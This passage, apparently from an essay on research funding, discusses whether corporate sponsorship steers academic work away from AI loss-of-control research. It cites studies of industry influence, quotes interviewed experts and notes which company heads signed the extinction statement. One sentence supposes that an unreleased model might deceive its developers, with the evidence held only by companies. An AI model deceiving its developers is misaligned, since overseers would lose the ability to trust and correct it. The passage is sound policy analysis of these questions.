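People who fear loss of control can make the opposite complaint, that companies pay for AI that is useful, reliable and legal, so the research of a professor with a company sponsor will drift towards those qualities. Gnewuch and Ruas point out that industry's incentives can affect which questions seem worth pursuing and which answers lead to grants, awards and tenure. The lack of projects on loss of control at IBM's laboratory and in the consortium fits this complaint.

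Companies' control of data makes the problem worse. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) argues that technology differs from most global scientific problems because the companies that might face regulation also generate and hold the evidence. That includes any evidence that an unreleased model deceives its developers.

One expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) thought it "very problematic" that everyone assumes AI companies have the best scientists and so must know what they are talking about. Another wanted companies that do risky research to behave more like universities. A third said there is also prejudice against traditional academia, because people in AI safety tend to think that little of the good research has come from it. Students who believe that will leave for a company or a nonprofit, and the subject will shrink on campus even if no sponsor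 discourages it.

The signatories of the extinction statement are some evidence against this argument. They include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, dozens of those companies' employees, and two people from IBM. Companies that build the most powerful models also pay for research on loss of control, mostly by their own staff. Madry's move to OpenAI suggests that company money can draw such research away from MIT without reducing the total.

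The two complaints partly conflict. Some critics of catastrophe funding think AI companies like talk of extinction, while the other complaint is that company money pushes the subject aside. Both could be true of different companies, since IBM has little reason to talk about extinction, but a company that says it is building superintelligence can hardly avoid it.
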